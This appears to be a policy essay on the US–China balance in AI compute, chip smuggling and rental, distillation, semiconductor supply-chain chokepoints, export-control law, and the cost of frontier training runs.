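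A government that hosts an American data centre is in much the same position as Britain is with Google DeepMind. It could cut the electricity in an emergency, but it can't use the chips for a national project without the owner's consent, so counting them as national compute overstates what the government controls.

Most sites planned outside the two countries follow the same pattern. The largest on Epoch AI's list is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and then operate with several American companies. The list also includes a 1-gigawatt site in France that Mistral would use, a 1-gigawatt site that Reliance Industries is planning in India, and a South Korean project of up to 3 gigawatts. These three would be under more local control, although the French and Indian plans assume Nvidia chips. The list dates from 2025 and marks much of this as uncertain,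 so it is better evidence of what countries hope to build than of their actual capacity.

### Smuggled and rented chips

All three measures probably understate how much compute Chinese developers can use. The ownership figures explicitly exclude chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts with chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. Indictments and press investigations allege diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from two large schemes. Epoch reduces this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached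 China, then scales it up for undetected schemes. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, though the rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

The other approach starts with the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The model multiplies the estimated number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (from a couple of hundred to 12,000). With an allowance for some buyers who don't use dealers, the median estimate is 700,000 chips.

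The two results agree fairly well, and both are close to earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the three sources are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its grey-market model from it. Much also depends on the assumed detection rate, which is based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

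Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If Chinese customs records include some smuggled chips, the customs measure may already count them, which could be one reason it gives China twice the share that the ownership measure does.

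The scale has probably grown since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so this would be at least a million H100-equivalents, and more if many of the chips are newer. Individual cases tend to be small and disputed. Bloomberg saw documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents.

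Even at the high end of the estimated range, smuggled chips would still leave China far behind in computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of a world total of around 22 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises China's share from a little over 5 percent to about 8 percent. Adding the highest figure in the interval raises it to about 13 percent, and would mean that smugglers had supplied more than half of China's AI compute, a remarkable failure of export controls.

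Renting is harder to measure, and much of it has been legal. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The subsidiary accounted for 73 percent of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, the British company that runs the site. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. Their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, may reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents, which are counted as Oracle's in the ownership figures. By rated speed, that would equal more than half a million H100s, so one rental agreement could provide nearly as much computing power as the median estimate for all smuggling up to 2025.

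This route narrowed in November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its overseas cloud partners to keep a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack rose to $2.8 million. Two weeks later, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that rental prices for the same chip were falling elsewhere in Asia, and quoted the head of a trading company as saying that the region's data centres are "trying to broker it into the US". If the new restrictions were working, one would expect prices to rise inside China and fall outside it, as they did. The price changes also suggest that Chinese customers had been using a good deal of the compute that the customs measure assigns to other Asian countries.

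Some official Chinese counts put China ahead of the United States. None of the estimates above comes close to that, even with every allowance for smuggling and rental. Such totals depend heavily on the unit used. Counting chips instead of their computing power raises China's share from 10 to 18 percent, and including ordinary servers could move it further. China discloses little, so any estimate needs wide error bars, but that is no reason to prefer the official counts.

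### How large is the American lead?

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from five to one to about ten to one, mostly because they use different measures. The AI Futures Project uses five, which matches the cluster list. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, uses roughly seven, in line with the customs data. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compared the compute that the top five laboratories on each side can use, and in December 2026 put the ratio at about ten to one. This comparison is the most relevant to a question about frontier developers because it counts rented chips and leaves out those that run shopping sites and video feeds.

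Single sites show the same gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as all of China had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

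Horinger also uses much more power per unit of compute than Colossus 2. Its chips and servers draw about 170 megawatts, compared with about 946 for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's September ranking of data centres. Horinger therefore uses 18 percent of the power to deliver 7 percent of the compute. This matters less in China than it would elsewhere because China can build power stations quickly, but it still means electricity alone won't close the gap. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Horinger is only one site, and Chinese companies may have others that outsiders have not found.

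Revenue is the other big difference. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The comparison understates American revenue because it leaves out Google. It may also understate Chinese revenue, since some of those companies earn money from AI indirectly, when it brings customers to their cloud services or improves their advertising. A company that gives its model away also earns nothing from most of the model's users. Chinese open-weight models can therefore have a large share of use, as they do on OpenRouter, but a small share of revenue.

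The loop that Winter-Levy and Leicht describe depends on income, though, because income pays for the next round of chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones did in 2025, and that export controls make compute in China about 60 percent more expensive than it would otherwise be. At those rates, Chinese companies would get less than a sixth as much compute as American ones. The group concluded that the gap would stay about the same size, but judging by customs data for early 2026, it has probably grown.

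Parrack thinks the ratio will matter more over time. Once AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, a laboratory with more chips can run more of them, and more experiments, at once. A country with more chips can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if it chooses, its armed forces. On this view, a lead of a few months in model quality matters less than having nine times the compute.

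Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. At the end of 2025, China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. This was almost three times what xAI had and a little over a third of what Google had. Giving all of it to one laboratory would create a very well-equipped frontier developer, but would shut down almost every other use of AI in the country. The government would also have to get Huawei and Nvidia chips in many different places to work together. Pooling could therefore keep China in the race for the best model, but it would not increase China's total compute.

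### Why are Chinese models as good as they are?

One country has a seventh or a tenth of the compute, but its developers usually trail by only four to nine months, and in July they came within three points of the lead.

Part of the answer is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much went into any one model. The AI Futures Project notes that both countries' chips are divided among many companies and uses. The five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Training one strong model takes a small part of China's supply, and Chinese developers have worked hard to use compute efficiently. A shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments a laboratory can try, how much practice a model gets on long tasks, and how many customers the laboratory can serve. Chinese models' weak results on long tasks fit this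 account.

The more contentious explanation is distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than working out good answers independently, and the new model can pick up skills that took the stronger model's developer a great deal of compute to produce. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation isn't illegal in general, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

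In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that one American official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks in July as a standard technique.

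Whether frontier AI has one player or two depends partly on how much China relies on distillation. If distillation is the main reason for China's position at the frontier, China would be a fast follower that depends on access to American models, and American companies could slow it by guarding their systems better. If distillation is one factor among several, China would keep most of its position without it.

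Public evidence doesn't settle this. Heavy distillation would explain Chinese models' weakness on unseen questions, but so would tuning them to well-known tests. Ahmed lists export controls and a distillation crackdown among the pressures on Chinese laboratories this autumn. The American lead grew in those months, though new American releases could also explain that. If the gap stays wide through 2027 while access remains restricted, Washington's account will be much more credible.

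The American companies that complain about distillation also stand to gain from stopping it. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in AI and describes export controls on chips as "incredibly successful", though it accepts that Chinese laboratories have built models close to American ones in intelligence. It may well be right about the chips, but it competes with the companies it wants the government to restrain.

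Neither side much disputes that distillation helps a follower catch up but helps a leader much less, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Even by the American official's account, China can therefore stay close behind as long as it can access the leading models, but that account gives no reason to expect China to pull ahead.

### Is China running the same race?

Some analysts think comparing the two countries by compute misses what China is trying to do. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers and companies are running several AI races at once, and care more about making models efficient, getting people and businesses to adopt them, and building AI into machines and other physical things. A few companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about artificial general intelligence, but in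 his account they are not typical.

JPMorganChase warns that people who concentrate on fast-moving developments may miss the slower parts of the competition. The bank also expects China to develop something comparable to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities human experts have missed, and the balance to shift again when it does.

It is hard to say how much of this is choice. Chan attributes it to both limited access to compute and capital and Beijing's priorities, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives the same two causes. A company that can't buy enough chips will become interested in efficiency. But when Chinese laboratories can get more computing power, so far they seem to take it. They rent abroad, reportedly pay black-market prices, and trained Kimi K3 to compete directly with the best American models. There may soon be better evidence, because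 President Trump said in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. For now, "different races" seems a fair description of how China spends its effort, but less so of what its leading laboratories want.

Still, if Späth is right that other states only need AI that is good enough, China can be a full second supplier to them with a tenth of the compute, because they run its open-weight models on whatever hardware they have.

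The hardware that runs Chinese models is often American. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the chips and cloud services that secure the American advantage also help Chinese models spread. Washington may see this as a leak. Other governments have a reason for caution, because one that picks a Chinese model to avoid depending on the United States may still depend on American chips to run it.

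## Does control of AI chips run through two countries or several?

Premise 3 is that the United States and China dominate the design of AI chips. This is true of the United States but overstates the position of China, whose chips are much weaker and far fewer. The larger problem is that chips must also be manufactured, and neither country can make leading AI chips in volume without factories, machines and memory from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Anyone who argues that other states are rule-takers has to explain why these four would have so little say.

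### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but has no factory that can make them, so it sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to order. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon, and a lithography machine prints the pattern of each layer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. ASML also dominates the market for the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where its competitors are Nikon and Canon of Japan. A factory with only DUV machines can still print fairly small features by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and costs more. Other machines, mostly American and Japanese, lay down materials, etch them and inspect the result.

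This process produces a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chips, so designers put several side by side. They add stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the dies to supply them with data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make essentially all the HBM in leading chips. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the memory on a base with thousands of very fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large dies with eight stacks of HBM.

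The factories also need refined materials. Japanese companies are the largest makers of silicon wafers, and China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require.

Akimitsu puts most of these steps on the HHI scale:

| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Chinese and American developers | 19% (one company) | About 1,150 |
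| Cloud services | American hyperscalers | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Mostly American companies | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | 86% | Not given |
| Making the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan | 92% | Not given |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
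| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |

Nvidia's 86 percent probably leaves out many of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Including them would reduce Nvidia's share but not the United States' share.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from models to raw materials, and that public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the chain. The comparison exaggerates the rise, because the model and memory figures count companies while the gallium figure counts countries. If Chinese developers count as one supplier and American developers as another, the July usage figures give models a score of about 5,400. Memory rises to about 6,600 when counted by country. SK Hynix has 57 percent, and the company-level index of 4,174 implies 21 or 22 percent each for Samsung and Micron, so SK Hynix and Samsung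 together give South Korea nearly four-fifths. The order stays the same, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is much smaller.

The AI chip supply chain is highly concentrated by country at nearly every step, but the dominant country changes from one step to the next. This fits poorly with a two-player account of AI.

### How much of the world's AI chips does China make?

China has several capable chip designers, including Cambricon, Alibaba and the leader, Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider, with Huawei's chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million. Huawei's share of that computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the estimate's range. Huawei's best chip this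 year, the Ascend 950, has about half the rated speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

This comparison covers only Huawei and Nvidia. It leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, but also Google, Amazon and AMD, so the national gap is probably of a similar order. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters when a model is generating its answers, than on rated speed, and it connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. But its software is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

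Manufacturing limits Huawei's output more than design does. US controls keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from getting EUV machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

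China may be the second player in frontier models, but in chipmaking it depends on the same few countries as everybody else, and has worse access to them than most. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have Chinese-made HBM. About 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the remaining 750,000 will use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

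### Lost supply matters more than price

Akimitsu argues that the chokepoints behind AI hardware are dangerous because some of the inputs cost so little, rather than because a monopolist could raise prices, which is the usual worry. Let *p* be the price of an input, *x* the amount used in each chip, and *C* the total cost of the chip. The input's share of the cost is *θ* = *px*/*C*, so a 1 percent rise in its price raises the cost of the chip by only *θ* percent.

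Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost. A tenfold increase in its price would make the chip less than 1 percent more expensive, which Nvidia's customers would hardly notice. But if the chip needs gallium and none is available, nobody can make the chip. A supplier of a cheap but essential input therefore has little to gain from charging more, but can do great damage by refusing to sell.

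China's 99 percent share of gallium production has not let it stop American companies from getting their chips. It required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024, and prices outside China rose sharply. Nvidia's output still grew from about 4.5 million chips in 2025 to an estimated 5.9 million in 2026. Stockpiles and purchases through third countries may have filled the gap, or AI chips may need too little gallium for a shortage to matter yet.

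The price argument also fits memory less well than gallium, because HBM is a substantial part of an AI chip's cost. According to Epoch AI, rising memory prices and short supply are leading even Nvidia, which has the world's largest HBM allocation, to lower the memory specification of next year's flagship chip. The Korean memory makers can therefore put pressure on their customers without withholding supply.

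Cutting off supplies also takes effect faster at some steps of chip production than at others. A packaging plant that lost its supply of memory chips would stop when its stocks ran out. A factory that could not buy new lithography machines would keep printing chips on the ones it had, probably for years, unless the supplier also stopped servicing them. This is why servicing has become one of the main disputes between Washington and its allies.

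Suppliers at some chokepoints are easier to replace than the HHI suggests. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are spread across more countries than the mining. Gallium has no deposits of its own, but refiners can recover it as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supply appeared. With subsidies, buyers could probably replace much of the Chinese supply within several years. EUV lithography machines are much harder to replace. Epoch AI doubts that China's effort to build advanced lithography machines will succeed before 2030.

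### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML's monopoly gives the Dutch government power over who can make advanced chips, but it shares that power with Washington because of the foreign direct product rule. Export controls normally apply to goods leaving a country's own territory. This rule extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or tools. Washington used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and in October 2022 to restrict advanced AI chips bound for China.

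In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the rule to many kinds of chipmaking machines, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Broadly, a foreign machine can fall under it in three ways:

- The machine is itself a direct product of certain American technology or software.
- It comes from a factory whose major equipment is a product of such technology.
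- It contains a component from a factory of that kind.

The test for components is so broad that a single ordinary chip can bring an entire Dutch lithography machine under American law. The bureau found American tools so common in chip factories that it presumes the maker of any integrated circuit used at least one, and lithography machines contain many integrated circuits. The rule covers only listed types of machine and certain destinations and companies, most importantly in China. Those limits are policy choices, and Washington could extend the rule without changing the legal theory.

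The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries whose exports are largely exempt from the rule, including the Netherlands and Japan but not Taiwan or South Korea. Countries with equivalent controls can also qualify for some exemptions. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memo from a Washington consultancy, described this as an exchange in which Japan and the Netherlands would soon announce related controls.

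The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted some exports of chipmaking equipment to China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with Washington to restrict more equipment, and both introduced licensing rules that year. The Dutch rules limited exports of some DUV machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Both governments had their own security concerns about Chinese chipmaking, but they probably would not have acted when they did without American pressure.

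The Netherlands and Japan kept some freedom over the details. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, including equipment they can no longer sell there, while their American competitors Applied Materials, KLA and Lam are not allowed to.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would remove much of this freedom. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it in April 2026 to put companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same restrictions as their American rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that government agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories concerned, and the Commerce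 Department would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with the supplier countries. If the talks failed, the department would have to apply American controls to the foreign equipment, so an ally would gain little by holding out.

The Dutch foreign ministry called measures with this kind of reach "unacceptable between partners". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but also that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* says the sponsors removed some restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies. The revised bill still contained a countrywide restriction on ASML's DUV immersion machines, the most advanced kind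 of DUV equipment.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) named it among three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three such bills, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed.

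### What does a government need in order to use a chokepoint?

A government with a monopoly supplier within its borders has power over that supplier's customers only if they have no quick substitute. The government must also have the legal authority to stop exports, be able to bear the retaliation, and be willing to act.

A company may have its headquarters in one country and its factories in another, which can complicate the question of which government has legal authority over it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, records headquarters and production locations separately for 137 elements of the AI supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine of those elements, but only one involves production on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one element supplied by its own companies and four involving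 production on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor production in a country is enough by itself to establish that its government has control.

In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips headquartered in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner would move technology out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands had the legal power to intervene because Nexperia was headquartered there, but China could retaliate effectively by cutting off the plant's exports.

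**ASML** easily meets the first condition. Its headquarters and main assembly plant are also in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government can stop its exports, and has done so against China. But ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could hold up the supply of new machines even without the foreign direct product rule.

ASML could survive losing its sales to China. It expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from there, down from nearly a third in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion. Losing them would hurt, but ASML made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter alone and has more AI-driven demand than it can easily meet. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest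 in saying so, but he may be right about the incentive, because customers tend to start paying for alternatives once a chokepoint has been used, which makes it less valuable.

Losing American customers, parts and goodwill would be much more serious. So far the Netherlands has used its control over ASML to restrict sales to China, largely at Washington's urging, and to resist further restrictions. There is no public sign that it has threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, or from TSMC, to get better terms. It probably won't, because it depends on the United States for so much else, including its defence.

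**TSMC** is almost as hard to replace as ASML. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips, and TSMC has started production in Arizona, but together they could not soon replace Taiwan's output. Taiwan licenses exports of strategic goods and has shown that it will use this power against a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which was downgrading Taiwan's representative office. It suspended them within days, pending talks. Taiwan could hardly risk doing the same to the United States, because it relies on American weapons and the chance of American help in a war, and its most important customers are American.

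**The Korean memory makers** provide the clearest evidence that a chokepoint can work. Chinese companies lost legal access to leading HBM in December 2024, and HBM is now the main limit on Huawei's production. But the US government, not South Korea's, cut off that access. It could do so because American rules covered memory made in Korean factories, just as they cover Dutch machines.

South Korea also has less leverage than its companies' market share suggests. Micron would gain from any Korean embargo, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its HBM production. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China that need American permission to import some equipment, so either superpower could retaliate against them. South Korea's defence depends on its alliance with the United States. Like the Netherlands and Taiwan, it has the most leverage over countries it has little reason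 to threaten.

Japan has a broader but less visible position in materials and equipment, and has used it before. In 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. The Korean factories kept running, and the South Korean government spent heavily on other sources of supply.

In each of these cases, customers have few quick substitutes, and the host government has at least some legal power over sales. But it may be unwilling to use that power and could face retaliation, especially when the target is the United States. American law can also control the same companies' sales, so the United States often gets more use from an allied chokepoint than the host country does.

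### What if Taiwan's factories stopped?

A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could stop chipmaking and packaging at the same time, because TSMC does most of both in Taiwan. Existing data centres would keep running, so the immediate loss would be growth in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, slightly more than all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. At that rate, a year's interruption would deprive the world of about as much compute as it already had.

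A long interruption would help China relative to the United States, but mostly by holding the United States back. American companies would lose the most new capacity, though they would still have most of the chips already in use. China would lose less, since Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC for its logic dies, but it wouldn't pull ahead quickly. On Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that rate, it would need roughly six to eight years to match what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

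Countries other than the United States and China would probably fare worse. New chips would be scarce and expensive, and the hyperscalers would have the money to outbid other buyers and long-standing contracts with the remaining suppliers. A government that had planned a national data centre for the following year might not get one. This risk does not depend on American or Chinese export policy, and a country that doesn't already have the chips can't remove it through a close alliance with Washington or a large budget for sovereign compute.

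Taiwan does benefit from this dependence. Many Taiwanese speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will help prevent an attack because they need the island's factories. This need may well influence American policy, though nobody can measure by how much. The shield works only while Taiwan keeps exporting chips, which gives Taiwan a reason to be a reliable supplier and makes a threat to stop exports less believable. Each new TSMC plant abroad reduces the damage an interruption in supply would do, and so probably weakens the shield a little.

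### How much say do these states really have?

The Netherlands and Japan have had real influence over the controls on their own companies. They wrote their own rules and obtained exemptions from the American ones, and their companies could service machines in China for years after American companies had lost that right. They adopted Washington's general aim but had some part in setting the terms, so it would go too far to call them rule-takers on this issue. The MATCH Act would be a good test of how much influence they still have. If it passes and the two governments negotiate substantially looser controls within the 150 days, their position is stronger than the bill's sponsors assume. If American controls take effect instead, they had less bargaining power than their market shares suggested.

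It is much less clear that they can turn this influence into access to frontier AI. The obvious way would be to ask for guaranteed supplies of chips or models in return for cooperation on export controls, which would be far less risky than an embargo. Governments may be doing this privately, but their published policies suggest that many have not thought much about what they have to offer. The 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov analysed concentrate heavily on subsidies, standards and data, and omit about a third of the supply chain's elements.

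Most other countries don't have this option. Many in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe have companies in only one or two of the chain's 14 layers, and seldom in a step that customers would struggle to replace. Perhaps half a dozen governments have something in the chip supply chain that Washington and Beijing both need, but for a country like Kenya or Argentina, the chain mostly means depending on more foreign suppliers.

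## Is frontier development too expensive for a national budget?

Premise 4 is that the capital for frontier development is private, located in the United States and China, and more than any other state can budget. The two sides of this question quote costs that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Both figures are sound, but they measure different things. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek priced the final training run at $5.6 million, and many readers concluded that almost anyone could build a frontier model. Brookings compares national AI projects with the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to invest in 2026.

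A frontier developer has to pay for the final training run that produces a model, the experiments that come before it, and the data centre. To stay at the frontier, it also has to fund a continuing programme that employs staff, serves users and buys new chips every few years. Many states could afford the final run, but very few could afford the programme, mainly because its cost is growing so fast.

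### What one training run costs

The usual historical baseline comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each of which was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Chips are still useful after a run ends, so the study charges each run only for the value its chips lose while it lasts:

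cost ≈ *V* × (*H* / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

*V* is the value of one chip at the start of training, including its share of the server and network. *H* is the total number of chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last two terms multiply to about 0.32, the yearly rate at which hardware loses value as better chips appear. At that rate, a chip worth $100 today is worth about $72 a year later. The cost of electricity is then added to the result.

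By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware it ran on cost about $800 million to buy. The cost of the leading runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. As a check, Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates. Those costs were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate.

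The growth estimate has since risen to 3.5-fold a year in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. This is consistent with two other trends on the same page. Training compute grows fivefold a year, while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so cost should grow about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49).

The current cost of training a frontier model is less certain than its growth rate. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 to show that the most expensive known training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. That is a little over half of what growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced. Costs may have grown more slowly, but the gap is more likely due to missing data, because Epoch AI has little information on closed frontier models released since early 2025.

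A government that owns no AI chips would have to rent them, and its bill would be higher. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculate the rental cost of a training run by dividing its total operations by the number one chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. They use Nvidia's H800, which can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training usually achieves 15 to 35 percent of that, and they assume a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

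At 25 percent utilization and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training Kimi K2 Thinking would have cost about $9 million, Qwen3-Max $34 million, GPT-5 $150 million and Grok 4 $1.1 billion. These rough figures are probably too low, because reinforcement learning, a large part of the training of recent models, uses chips less efficiently, and rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Still, $1 billion is a reasonable round estimate of the cost of renting chips for one of the largest training runs of 2025. Some of the newest runs may have cost several billion.

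### The experiments behind the run

Before the final run, a developer tries out ideas at smaller scale, generates training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which the final runs for released models took only about $500 million. (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that year that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run.)

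MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs took about 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI. At these companies, research compute as a whole cost roughly four to ten times as much as the final runs alone. DeepSeek acknowledged in its report that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research.

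MiniMax and Z.ai have each built one of China's strongest models of 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Both companies have surely raised their spending since, and Z.ai's figure omits the cost of hardware it owns. But almost any rich country could afford sums of that size, and so could many that are not rich.

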